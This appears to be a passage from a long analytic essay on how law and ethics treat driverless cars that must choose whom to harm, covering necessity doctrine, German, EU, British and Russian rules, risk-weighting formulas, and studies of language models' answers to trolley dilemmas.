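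His answer to the third crash is more surprising, because the children did nothing to endanger the passenger. Coca-Vila argues that the person who must bear the bad luck is not always the one the danger is heading for. He imagines a driver who is parking when he sees a runaway lorry coming towards him. The driver pulls out of its way, and the lorry kills two children who were playing behind his car. The driver has done nothing unlawful, since anyone may move their own car. Similarly, an emergency lane exists for vehicles that cannot stop, so in Coca-Vila's view whoever was in the lane had to bear the danger from the outset.

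The comparison is doubtful because the parked driver only stops shielding the children, while the driverless car runs them over. The people who planned the lane presumably also expected it to be empty. If their plan decides the case, whether a bystander must die depends on a line painted by a road engineer.

The fourth crash has no such plan, and both potential victims contributed to the danger. Coca-Vila would have the car draw lots. This treats the two equally and prevents a programmer from favouring one race or sex. Unlike a human driver, a computer has time to draw lots, and nobody can tamper with the result before the car acts on it.

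He would not give larger groups better odds. If two pedestrians are on one side and a motorcyclist is on the other, each side has a chance of 1/2, and the expected number of deaths is

½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

Giving the two pedestrians a 2/3 chance of being spared would reduce the expected deaths per crash from 1.5 to about 1.33, and always sparing them would reduce the figure to 1. For someone who thinks numbers matter, an average of half an extra death per crash is a serious drawback of equal odds. Rafiee, Wu and Sattar (2023) also propose a randomised system for certain moral dilemmas in *Philosophical and Legal Approach to Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*. Both proposals still require ranking people's claims, because the developer has to decide which claims are equal before the car can draw lots between them.

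In the last crash, Coca-Vila spares the rider without a helmet only because the other rider's injury would be minimal. If the other rider would break a bone, he would let the unprotected rider die, since that rider had exposed himself to greater injury by breaking the rule on helmets. This is harsh, because the rider would die to save a stranger from a fracture. Santoni de Sio would not let a car target a rider for going without a helmet. He also objects to steering into the safer of two vehicles, because people would then have less reason to buy safe ones.

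### What English and American precedents allow

Santoni de Sio looks for guidance in cases that courts have already decided. From the case of the conjoined twins he takes three conditions for a planned killing: the victim was preventing the other person from surviving, would have died soon anyway, and died with a public authority's permission. He then imagines a crash that meets at least the first two. Six vehicles are about to fall from a high bridge because one of them, carrying only a toddler, is out of control and will push the others over. A programmer has instructed her car to knock such a vehicle off the bridge so that everyone else survives. He thinks a court might acquit her of murder.

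In 2017 he considered this far-fetched because cars could not sense and calculate that much. Better sensors would not make his conditions much easier to meet, since few people hit by cars are preventing anyone's survival. He would not allow a program that, in ordinary crashes, systematically hits people who would otherwise not be involved.

He gives several reasons why lawyers distrust adding up lives. Lives may have no common measure, or a person in an emergency may lack the time or information to apply one. Or people may have rights that nobody can trade against one another, whatever their lives are worth. A faster computer helps only with the lack of time and information. It could estimate how likely each person is to survive an impact, but it could not create a common measure where none exists or override anyone's right to life.

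In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), the American lifeboat case that Coleridge knew, the judge told the jury that sailors who were not needed to navigate the boat had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers. A car manufacturer has a duty to protect its customers, as the sailors had a duty to protect their passengers. But the sailors could have given up their own places, whereas a manufacturer that puts its customers first shifts the danger to pedestrians who never dealt with the company.

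Santoni de Sio thinks the duty to avoid pedestrians and cyclists is probably strict enough to require the passenger's death if there is no other way to avoid hitting them. But he says manufacturers should not be allowed or encouraged to program cars to sacrifice their passengers, and he wants roads designed so that the conflict rarely arises. Better roads would help, but the developer still has to write an instruction for the crashes that remain.

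He wanted an answer that people with different moral theories could share, but a reply, *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* (2018), argues that his answer relies on principles that utilitarians have reason to reject. It offers another reading of necessity that yields a partial answer. Under the Pareto standard, one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. People with very different theories might agree to a killing that left the victim no worse off, such as one where the victim would have died in the same crash anyway. They would still disagree about the cyclist, who would otherwise have ridden home safely.

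### A system that changes its own rules

All these proposals assume that the car will do what its developer intended. Radutniy expected AI systems to become able to improve and copy themselves, and eventually to develop their own goals. He thought nobody could then predict whether such a system would save its passengers, or which harm it would consider the lesser. He concluded that neither the passengers nor the developer could be responsible for its decision. He would hold the system itself responsible as an "electronic person", a legal subject alongside human beings and companies.

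In a conference paper published in Odesa, Radutniy would acquit everyone else. He argues that if the program that caused the death differs substantially from the one that left the factory, the manufacturer has done nothing dangerous, and punishing it would violate the principle of legal certainty. The user may not know the traffic rules and did not make the final decision. Another Ukrainian scholar, Myslyvyi, would hold the driver in the vehicle responsible for the autopilot's mistakes. Radutniy accepts this only where a human makes the final decision. This limit seems right, since there is little point in blaming a passenger who was asleep on the back seat.

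Radutniy's defence of the manufacturer is less convincing. Selling a car that can change how it compares lives is itself an act, and a company that knows the car can do this has taken a risk with other people's lives. Article 42 does not excuse knowingly taking that risk, even for a useful purpose. Radutniy expects manufacturers to warn their customers, but the warning will not reach pedestrians. They also need legal certainty, because they cannot adapt their behaviour to a rule that nobody knows.

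Radutniy's prediction applies only if people do not keep complete control over the system. A developer might let a system improve its steering and braking but prevent any change to its rule for comparing harms. If she could do this and chose not to, she would be accountable for that decision. If no developer could do it reliably, that would be a reason not to let the system choose between harms.

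It is also unclear what convicting an electronic person would achieve. Engineers could correct the program without a trial, and a system with no property of its own could not compensate the victim's family. Radutniy identifies a real problem, because it would be unfair to convict someone of a killing she could not have foreseen or prevented. But in such cases civil liability and insurance could at least compensate the family without convicting her or treating the car as an offender.

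### What delegation gains and what it costs

The strongest reason for using driverless cars is that they might prevent many deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue that under plausible conditions, driving oneself would become as impermissible as driving drunk. In that case they would favour a ban on new conventional cars, for much the same reasons that support compulsory vaccination. Radutniy cites an estimate that human error causes up to 90 per cent of road accidents, and Coca-Vila expects driverless cars to reduce accidents by 90 per cent. The second figure does not follow from the first, because software can make mistakes that people would not.

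Even if the estimate is right, it mainly supports letting computers drive. Most of the benefit would come from preventing crashes caused by distracted or drunk drivers, and very little from how cars choose a victim when someone has to die. Someone could accept Bhargava and Berkey's argument and still want every car to brake and stay in its lane. That rule also affects who dies, but it does not require the car to identify or compare the people in its way.

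The case for also letting the car compare harms depends on speed, consistency and openness. A computer can consider several manoeuvres in the time it takes a driver to notice the danger. It does not panic, and it can apply the same rule to a stranger and to its owner's child. If the developer has written the rule down, lawyers and the public can examine it before anyone dies, which they can't do with a driver's reflexes. They can't examine it in advance if the system keeps changing it, so the second form of delegation lacks one of the main advantages of the first.

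Consistency can also do harm. Drivers who choose badly in a panic hit different kinds of people, but if a manufacturer installs one mistaken rule in a hundred thousand cars, it will harm the same kind of person every time. Santoni de Sio notes that calculations about a single crash leave out such long-term effects, including how the rule affects people who know it always disadvantages them.

Radutniy worries mainly about freedom. A driver who kills two pedestrians to save himself has made a choice and is prepared to go to prison for it. In a driverless car, the passengers have no say, and the decision happens too fast for them to follow. But bus passengers also have no say in what the driver does, and the pedestrian has no say in any of these cases. Radutniy mentions that passengers might choose a setting before the journey, for example to always protect themselves or to let the car sacrifice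 them for a child. Santoni de Sio thinks the law might accept a passenger's informed consent to his own sacrifice, though he doubts anyone would give it. A setting that sacrifices pedestrians is different because they have not consented to it.

Radutniy prefers a machine that follows the law and has no moral outlook. He points out that the Ukrainian criminal code of 2001 replaced the aim of re-educating offenders with that of correcting their behaviour, since society can only ask people to obey the law, whatever they believe. He argues that a car which strictly obeys the law acts morally by definition. If causing harm in extreme necessity were immoral, he reasons, Article 39 would be immoral too.

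But Lisova thinks exactly that about its permission to kill one person to save another. Radutniy also concedes that a car could act immorally by obeying the laws of a totalitarian state. If so, obedience is not enough, and someone needs a moral standard to judge whether the law should be obeyed. The problem also arises outside dictatorships. A car that kills a pedestrian to save its only passenger obeys the literal text of the Ukrainian article but breaks the Russian one, and comparing the two texts does not show which result is right.

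People will disagree about the rule whoever writes it, but it matters who has the authority to settle the disagreement. Santoni de Sio wants a public authority to decide, preferably an elected one, because private companies might abuse the power or extend it from clear cases to doubtful ones. A public procedure can also produce a legitimate decision even when citizens disagree about whether it is moral. A binding rule could give the developer the justification she otherwise lacks, as long as the rule was constitutional. But legislators would have to state openly which lives a car should save, and they may prefer not to. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving.

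## Rules written for automated vehicles and what the vehicles do

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, proposed rules for such dilemmas in 2016, five years before that act. Radutniy reports three: a car should damage property rather than injure a person, nobody may classify people by size, age or the like, and the manufacturer is liable if something happens. Dobrindt also wanted every self-driving car to have a black box and a human driver. Radutniy regards the driver as a concession to habit and doubts that a person suddenly taking over would do better than a mature system.

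He tests each of the three rules against existing law. In his view, preferring damage to property fully meets the requirements of Article 39. That is true of most crashes, but Article 39 only allows a person to damage property to avert a greater harm, while Dobrindt's rule requires the car to do so and puts every injury above every loss of property. If a lorry could avoid breaking a cyclist's finger only by ramming an empty house and setting it on fire, the rule would require it to hit the house, and a court applying Article 39 might well find that this exceeded the limits of extreme necessity.

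Radutniy considers the ban on classifying people consistent with the European Convention on Human Rights. The ban does not settle whether a car may choose by the number of victims, because counting people does not require classifying them. It is also unclear whether the ban covers distinguishing people by their conduct. Radutniy evidently thinks it does not, since he would have cars harm whoever broke the traffic rules.

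He again objects on grounds of legal certainty, this time to the manufacturer's liability, and cites a 2010 decision of Ukraine's Constitutional Court on penalties for traffic offences. Dobrindt's short formula covers both punishing a company and making it pay compensation, but the objection is much stronger against punishment.

### Germany puts life first

Dobrindt's ministry also convened an ethics commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers and others, which first met on 30 September 2016. Its 2017 report kept the priority of people over property and the ban on distinguishing between people by personal features, but was more cautious about choosing between one life and another. According to a 2023 Russian document, *Подходы к проблеме вагонетки* ("Approaches to the trolley problem"), the report concluded that such decisions depend on the situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour,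 so nobody can standardise them or program a car to make them in a way that is ethically beyond dispute.

The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. This distinction is hard to implement in software, because a car programmed in general to injure fewer people will still hit one person instead of five in a crash. The distinction therefore affects how a developer may defend the programming more than what the car does. The commission also held that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

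The legislature was briefer. In March 2021 the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) ("Draft act amending the Road Traffic Act and the Compulsory Insurance Act") proposed to let cars drive without a driver in areas that the authorities had approved. Parliament passed the act later that year. Under section 1e, such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

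- Its design must aim at avoiding and reducing damage.
- If it cannot avoid harming one of several different legal interests, it must take their importance into account, and the protection of human life has "the highest priority" ("die höchste Priorität").
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

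This is a ranking of interests, which the necessity articles lack, but it fixes only which interest comes first. It leaves open whether preventing a broken leg takes priority over saving a burning house.

The text doesn't mention numbers either. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the ban on weighting does not prevent a car from counting people. The duty to reduce damage even seems to favour counting. An opponent could argue from the word "further" that no more weighing is allowed once lives are at stake on both sides, but the phrase forbids further weighting only on the basis of personal characteristics. A developer who programs a car to hit one person instead of five has therefore not clearly broken section 1e.

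She could still break other laws. The obvious arguments against her would be the Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked aircraft and the criminal law on homicide. Some German lawyers reply that the state already decides in advance who will live, for example through the criteria for allocating donor organs, and that nobody regards those criteria as a violation of dignity. But that comparison leaves out the difference between killing people and failing to save them.

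Section 1e leaves other distinctions from the legal debate just as unresolved. Being a passenger is hardly a personal characteristic, and neither is crossing on red, so the text does not clearly forbid a car to favour its passengers or disfavour careless pedestrians. The priority of life is also unclear when death is possible but not certain. Suppose one manoeuvre will certainly cause three people to lose their legs, and another has a one in ten thousand chance of killing somebody. If life takes priority however small the risk, the car must maim the three. Few people would want that, but section 1e sets no threshold below which another interest can outweigh a risk to life.

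The German federal government's bill was more precise about traffic rules. If a car could continue only by breaking them, it had to put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which normally means stopping somewhere safe, and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. The supervisor, who did not have to watch the journey continuously, would decide whether to approve it. The car had to refuse a manoeuvre the supervisor ordered if it would endanger other road users or uninvolved people. This procedure works well when a car is stuck behind a parked van, but it doesn't help when a child runs into the road, because the supervisor cannot answer within a second.

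Dobrindt's formula would have made the manufacturer alone responsible, but the bill also gave duties to the keeper, who has to maintain the car and provide the supervisor. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and make a binding declaration that the car meets the technical requirements, including those on avoiding accidents. The manufacturer therefore has to vouch for the software even though the statute does not define how the software should choose between one victim and five. A research paper from the Bundestag (2026) nevertheless describes Germany as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving, which is fair because most other rules are even vaguer.

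### The European Union, Britain and the United Nations

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of automated driving systems, contains much the same ban on weighting people by personal characteristics as the German act. It also prohibits a system from treating the protection of people outside the vehicle as less important than the protection of those inside, a rule the German act lacks.

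That rule would exclude a policy described in Deineko's *Prospects of Legal Regulating Use of Driverless Transportation Vehicles* (2021). Some years earlier, a large German carmaker had caused controversy by declaring that in an emergency its systems would put the lives of the driver and passengers first. Deineko finds the company's logic understandable because few people would buy a car that would sacrifice them, and surveys of buyers support this. The European rule forbids the carmaker from ranking pedestrians below the car's occupants but does not require it to rank them higher. If the brakes fail and either the only passenger or one pedestrian must die, the regulation gives neither priority.

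Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard doesn't rank potential victims. Nobody can say whom a careful and competent driver would hit if the brakes failed, because care and competence don't determine that choice. The standard also leaves open how the safety benefit is divided between passengers and cyclists.

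United Nations rules deal mainly with control of the vehicle. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 allowed automated systems that a driver can switch off. Deineko argues that this driver could sit in a control centre and, for example, let a car cross a road marking to get past an accident. A separate UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The duty does not apply when every way of avoiding one collision causes another, which is the only situation in which a choice between victims arises.

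### A Russian rule on numbers that lasted three months

The clearest rule on the number of deaths came from Russia, but its authors withdrew it. In September 2023 a commission of the Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, an alliance of Russian companies working on AI, announced a first recommendation in *Проблема вагонетки* ("The Trolley Problem", 2023). A working group led by Elena Suragina of the telecoms company MTS and Alexander Krainov of Yandex had drafted it. Under this version, a system must avoid harming people, whatever other losses follow. If deaths are unavoidable, it should try to minimise their number and the seriousness of the damage, without giving one person priority over another.

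The companies and institutions that had signed the alliance's ethics code voted on the draft. Of those who voted, 62 per cent wanted to adopt it unchanged, 3 per cent abstained, and the rest either wanted amendments or opposed it as it stood. The commission still sent the text back for more research.

The December 2023 version, *Подходы к проблеме вагонетки*, has no rule on numbers. It states that all lives are equally valuable and that in practice the problem of whose life is worth more does not exist. It says developers should not build ethical choices about harm into the system, or let it assess risks ethically or choose between actions to minimise the consequences. Within three months, the same organisation had gone from saying that cars should count victims to saying that they should not compare outcomes at all. It is at least as likely that companies were reluctant to put their names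 to an instruction about whom to kill as that Russian industry rejected counting, and the vote makes the change hard to read as such a rejection.

The later text also falls short of its stated neutrality. Requiring a system to avoid harming people "whatever other losses follow" ranks people above property and animals. The document also lets a car break traffic rules in cases of extreme necessity, such as by exceeding the speed limit or crossing a road marking to avoid a collision. A car that crosses the marking may meet an oncoming motorcyclist. To decide whether to cross, the system has to compare the risk to the motorcyclist with the risk of the original collision, a comparison that the document elsewhere forbids.

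Developers whom the commission interviewed disagreed with one another. SberAutoTech, a Russian developer of driverless cars, thought it premature to trust algorithms to assess the risks of harm and choose the least bad option. Ivan Deilid, who heads software development for driverless vehicles at Innopolis University, thought that if a crash was inevitable, the car should calculate which manoeuvre was most likely to end safely and keep recalculating. The lorry maker KamAZ denied that there was any moral choice, but wanted the system to do everything it could to soften the collision. That aim is easy to accept when only one person is in the way, but when two people are in different places, the system has to choose whose collision to soften.

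### Braking early and staying in lane

Engineers mostly answer that a well-designed car will not have to choose whom to hit. Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, estimated that 99 per cent of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations, according to the Russian document. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's driverless car project, argued that a car which had to choose between a pram and a grandmother would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, and that the answer was almost always to brake. Dmitry Kulikov, technical director of the Russian company Evocargo, also expected the autopilot to brake before choosing whom to hit.

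Speed shows how much this can achieve. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs a distance of

d = v² / (2 × 7)

to stop from speed v, once the brakes are on. From 30 km/h that is about 5 metres, and from 50 km/h nearly 14. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one is still travelling at about 26 km/h when it hits her. Only the faster car could face a choice between hitting the child and swerving into someone else. Deilid makes the same point from the other side: a developer can create a trolley problem artificially by narrowing the safety zone or raising the speed. The December document accordingly asks developers to set limits for speed, distance, visibility and grip on the road.

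This is the engineers' best argument, but it means that the interests are compared earlier, when the speed is set. Driving at 30 km/h on every street would spare some children and lengthen passengers' trips. Whoever sets the speed is trading children's safety against passengers' time, even though no particular child is in view and the decision looks like an ordinary technical setting.

Early braking can't prevent every crash, because other people make mistakes. Deineko adapts the trolley problem to such a case. A child crosses the road where there is no crossing, and the car is too close to stop. An old man is standing on the narrow pavement, and the car will hit him if it swerves. Neither has seen the car. The car can predict that it will hit one of them, but not how badly that person will be hurt.

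If a child steps into the road and swerving could kill a bystander, a car that brakes and stays in its lane hits the child at a lower speed. The car does not compare the two lives, but the result is the same as under a rule that puts bystanders before people who have stepped into the road. The manufacturer knows this when it chooses the braking rule, but there are good reasons to choose it. The car is predictable, and it does not risk the bystander's life on an uncertain prediction of what a swerve would do. Deineko reports that the Munich ethicist Wolkenstein objects to trolley questions partly because they leave out this uncertainty.

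Some companies rely instead on the limits of their recognition software. The Chinese company Baidu told the Russian commission that its software makes no distinction by age or demographic group. It responds to an obstacle's distance, speed and size, and takes account of the likely effect of a collision on the obstacle. Such software can't follow an instruction to spare the young, but it can still produce unequal results. If it recognises small figures later than tall ones, the car will brake later for children.

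*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coffee machine that hands out coffee without waiting for an order. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but if it serves young men and never old women, it still discriminates. Evans and colleagues conclude that machines make no moral decisions, so their designers have to constrain what the machines do.

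### How spreading risk still ranks people

Their own proposal gives up the search for a victim and has the car estimate the risk that each manoeuvre imposes on each road user. For one person in one collision, the harm is

harm = vulnerability × change in speed,

where vulnerability depends on the type of road user and the kind of collision. A pedestrian has a higher value than someone inside a car. The expected harm is this figure multiplied by the probability of the collision, added up over everything that might happen. The car then applies a decision rule to the expected harms.

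The proposal contains no worked figures, so those in this example are invented. A pedestrian has stepped into the road, and the car can either brake in its lane or steer towards a crash barrier, close to a motorcyclist. If it brakes, it has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian and changing her speed by 20 km/h. Her vulnerability is 1, so her expected harm is 1 × 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the car steers away, she is safe, but the passenger (vulnerability 0.2) has a 75 per cent chance of a 40 km/h change in speed, and the motorcyclist (vulnerability 0.8) has a 50 per cent chance of a 15 km/h change. The passenger and the motorcyclist each have an expected harm of 6.

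| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Passenger | Motorcyclist | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Steer towards the barrier | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A utilitarian rule minimises total expected harm, so the car brakes and the pedestrian bears all the risk. A rule based on John Rawls's theory of justice minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, so the car steers away and two other people bear a larger combined risk. An egalitarian rule, which penalises unequal distributions of risk, also makes the car steer away. All three rules use the same estimates, and none includes a preference for pedestrians or passengers. They differ on who is put in danger because only the utilitarian rule places reducing total harm ahead of protecting the person who is worst off.

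The rule based on Rawls also depends on a danger threshold, and applies only as long as the harm to everyone else stays below it. The car may steer away from the pedestrian if the threshold is 7, but not if it is 5, because the harm to both the passenger and the motorcyclist would then be above the threshold. The pedestrian would again be in danger. Evans and colleagues would base the threshold on the probability of a serious injury, but they note that the detailed crash data needed for this are mostly in private databases.

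Each person can also have a weight, which Evans and colleagues call an ethical valence. In the example, weighting the pedestrian's harm by more than 1.2 reverses the utilitarian result, since 10 × 1.2 equals the 12 on the other side. Weighting the passenger's harm by less than two thirds also reverses it. The weights are meant to reflect what society finds acceptable, and possible criteria include age group, gender and type of road user. German and European law would forbid the first two. A weight for cyclists or pedestrians is harder to classify, because people can change their type of road user, for example by getting off a bicycle.

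These weights would affect every journey, not only crashes. In the ordinary driving software that Evans and colleagues describe, a higher weight makes the car slow down earlier or keep a greater distance from the person assigned that weight. On a narrow road, giving a cyclist on the right more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic on the left. The American engineer Noah Goodall, one of the writers summarised in the Russian document, considers how cars constantly divide risk among road users a larger ethical issue than the trolley problem.

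Evans and colleagues add two restrictions to the rule based on Rawls. The car must keep to the traffic code even in a dilemma, because people harmed by a breach could fairly complain, and it must not endanger anyone who had no part in the situation. They give the example of a ban on driving onto the pavement. Suppose the car in the table could also mount the pavement, with an expected harm of 4 to a man standing there and none to anyone else. This option has the lowest total expected harm and the lowest maximum for any one person, but the restriction still excludes it. The same restriction would protect the old man in Deineko's case. The uninvolved person thus gets a protection that none of the necessity articles explicitly provides, and the harm falls on the pedestrian or the child instead.

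The method also fits badly with the priority of life in section 1e. It measures harm by the probability of an injury that is at least serious, a class that ranges from some broken bones to death. Two manoeuvres can therefore have the same expected harm even though one is much more likely to kill. To satisfy the German act, a developer would have to treat death separately and decide how much more it counts than other serious injuries.

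Even the decision to test automated cars distributes risk. Russia began testing them on public roads in Moscow and Tatarstan in December 2018. Deineko points out that if the cars made accidents more likely, residents of those regions would face the extra danger without having had the chance to refuse. He adds that the cars may well be safer than the average driver, in which case people outside the test regions would have reason to complain.

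### What crash records can show

Reports from the companies and the early trials describe no case in which a vehicle had to choose between victims. Chatham said that his team's cars had never had to decide between a pram and a grandmother. Deineko, who followed the Russian news until 2021, knew of only one accident attributed to an automated vehicle, in Moscow in 2019, and the engineer on board had caused it. Both observations are old and come from small fleets, and Chatham had an interest in the answer.

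If a regulator reviewed the reports of a much larger fleet and also found no choice between victims, that would be good evidence that the dilemma is rare, but would not show that it never happens. If none of 1,000 serious crashes involved such a choice, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a country with tens of thousands of serious crashes a year, all involving driverless cars, that rate would mean dozens of cases.

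An empty record would be even weaker evidence of whether the cars rank people. A report normally includes whom a car hit and how fast it was going, but not which other manoeuvres the software considered and rejected. If a car brakes in its lane and hits a pedestrian, the report is the same whether the software had no alternative, ignored the alternatives, or compared the pedestrian with a motorcyclist and chose to hit the pedestrian. A swerve is no clearer, because if a car turns away from five people and kills a sixth, its software may have compared the number of people on each side, or may never have detected the sixth person.

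German law only partly improves on this. The federal government's bill required the keeper to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and allowed the Federal Motor Transport Authority to collect it. The list covers the car's position, speed and acceleration, the weather, the software version, the state of the safety systems and commands from outside. It does not expressly include the people the car detected, the harm it predicted for each of them, or the manoeuvres it rejected, all of which an investigator would need to determine whether the car had made a choice.

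Small risks spread over many trips are even harder to find in individual reports. If a fleet gives cyclists slightly too little room, each resulting crash looks like an accident that could have happened anyway. Detecting the pattern requires comparing injury rates for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers over many millions of kilometres, and roads and traffic may still explain part of the difference. A regulator could learn more by running the software through simulated crashes and changing one detail at a time, such as adding a second pedestrian or replacing an adult with a child.

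## How AI systems rank interests when tested

The results of changing one detail in a simulated crash are easiest to interpret when the tester knows what the software is meant to compare. If a developer has written an order of priorities into a program, anyone can read it, change it and see what happens. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and contain no such written order. Researchers have to infer one from a model's answers to many questions, and the answers often change with the wording of the questions.

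### A ranking written into a program

*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes a system that would help designers of automated cars justify their decisions. The designer enters rules, attaches a legal or ethical principle to each, and ranks the principles. When two chains of rules end in conflicting duties, the program compares the principles attached to the last rule in each chain and sets aside the duty with the lower-ranked principle.

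In one example, a car carrying a passenger named Roger meets a dog named Pongo on the road. Braking hard could endanger Roger. The car could also swerve into a street lamp or a tree, and hitting the tree would damage the car but leave Roger safe. Three rules do most of the work:

- Roger is a citizen, so the car must keep him safe, and must therefore not brake hard.
- Pongo is alive, so the car must not hurt him, and must therefore brake hard.
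- If the car must not hurt Pongo and is permitted not to brake hard, it must swerve.

The rule against braking hard rests on the principle that citizens' lives come first during driving. The other two rest on the principle that, when people are safe, an animal's life is worth more than property. Yu and Lu rank the principle about citizens higher, so the car must not brake hard. Not braking hard is therefore permitted, which triggers the rule on swerving. The same principle supports hitting the tree and hitting the lamp, so the manufacturer's own preference decides between them. Yu and Lu assume it would rather damage the car, which insurance may cover, than a public lamp. The car hits the tree, and Roger and Pongo are unharmed.

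If somebody swaps the order of the two principles but leaves every rule unchanged, the duty to brake hard prevails because the higher principle now supports it. The car may no longer refrain from braking hard, so the rule on swerving never applies. The car brakes hard and endangers Roger to protect a dog.

It also endangers him needlessly, since hitting the tree would have spared them both. A lawyer would catch this before comparing any interests, because necessity covers only harm that no other means could avoid. The mistake is in the second rule, which treats hard braking as the only way to protect the dog. The mistake does not appear under the original order, so a developer who tested only that order would not find it.

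Yu and Lu describe another way a result can reverse, using the example of a car with a human driver and a dog on board. The car's program ranks citizens' lives first, then life in general, then property, so it protects the driver first. If an AI system replaces the driver, the ranking stays the same, but the program classifies the AI system as property and protects the dog first.

An order of this kind gives little guidance when lives conflict. If the car had to hit either Roger or a pedestrian, the same principle would cover both, since both are citizens. Yu and Lu let the manufacturer's preference decide conflicts that the principles cannot resolve. That is harmless when the choice is between a tree and a lamp, but here the manufacturer would choose who dies unless somebody added another principle. The order also does not account for how many people are in danger or how likely the harm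 is. Any risk to Roger, however small, rules out hard braking.

Still, testers can compare a written ranking of values with its alternatives. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) explains a method by Trevor Bench-Capon that separates conclusions that hold under every ranking from those that hold only under some. In Roger's case, the car should keep him safe and not hurt the dog under both rankings, and only what it should do with its brakes depends on the ranking. A regulator could use the method to find which disagreements about values change what a car does, and ignore the rest.

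### Trolley problems for language models

The first tests of language models mostly borrowed dilemmas from the Moral Machine website. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer broadly matched those of the website's human users, but the models tended to be more uncompromising.

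Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put 460 dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages, listing the two groups of potential victims in both orders. To stop the models from avoiding the question, the prompt included the beginning of an answer, which broke off just before the name of the group that the car should save. For each model, Jin and colleagues calculated how often it spared humans, larger groups, women, the young, the fit and people of higher status. They then measured the distance from the human figures:

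distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²),

where each d is the difference on one of the six preferences. The distance can range from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o Mini deviated most, largely because it chose the same side nearly every time.

This probably does not make GPT-4o Mini's ranking less human, because the human figures are averages over a crowd. If half the users always spared women and half always spared men, the average would be 50 per cent, but no user would be close to it. A model with a firm rule may closely resemble one member of the crowd and still score badly.

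The effect of language is harder to dismiss. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to the human figures, animals fared better when the dilemma was in Georgian or Filipino than in most other languages. German and Ukrainian fell into one group of languages with similar answers, and English into another. Rewording the prompts also changed some answers. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 per cent of cases.

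These models are all old now, but the problem with the method is not limited to them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". This is a strong objection to any ranking based on a single wording, but a weaker one where the preference persisted when researchers varied the wording.

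A model's preference may hold in only one kind of dilemma. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on four dilemmas about people with different protected attributes. Every model showed significant biases, but the preferences varied by model and by dilemma. We therefore can't safely infer from a model's choices in a dilemma about a car how it would treat disabled patients competing for a ventilator.

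### How many American lives equal one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to extract a ranking, in *Utility Engineering*. They described two outcomes, asked the model which it preferred, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference for one outcome. The main set contained 500 outcomes, and they tested 23 models.

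The researchers first checked whether each model's answers formed a consistent order. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x cannot rank the three consistently. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, cycles appeared in less than 1 per cent of sets.

They then gave each outcome a utility, treated as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

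P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the model chooses each option half the time. If they differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, it chooses the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people as well as their country, and fitted a curve for each country:

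U(N) = a × ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of a single life, because ln 1 = 0, and a measures how much additional lives matter. The number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is therefore

N = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US).

For GPT-4o the answer was roughly ten. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

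Such a figure needs careful interpretation, because a high exchange rate can come from a strong preference for one country or from answers that hardly depend on the number of people. In the formula, if a is 1, a difference of about 2.3 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of ten. If a is only 0.5, the same difference gives a rate of about 100. Kuchuk refuses to add lives together, which corresponds to a = 0. Anyone who shared that refusal but had even a slight preference for one nationality would have an infinite exchange rate.

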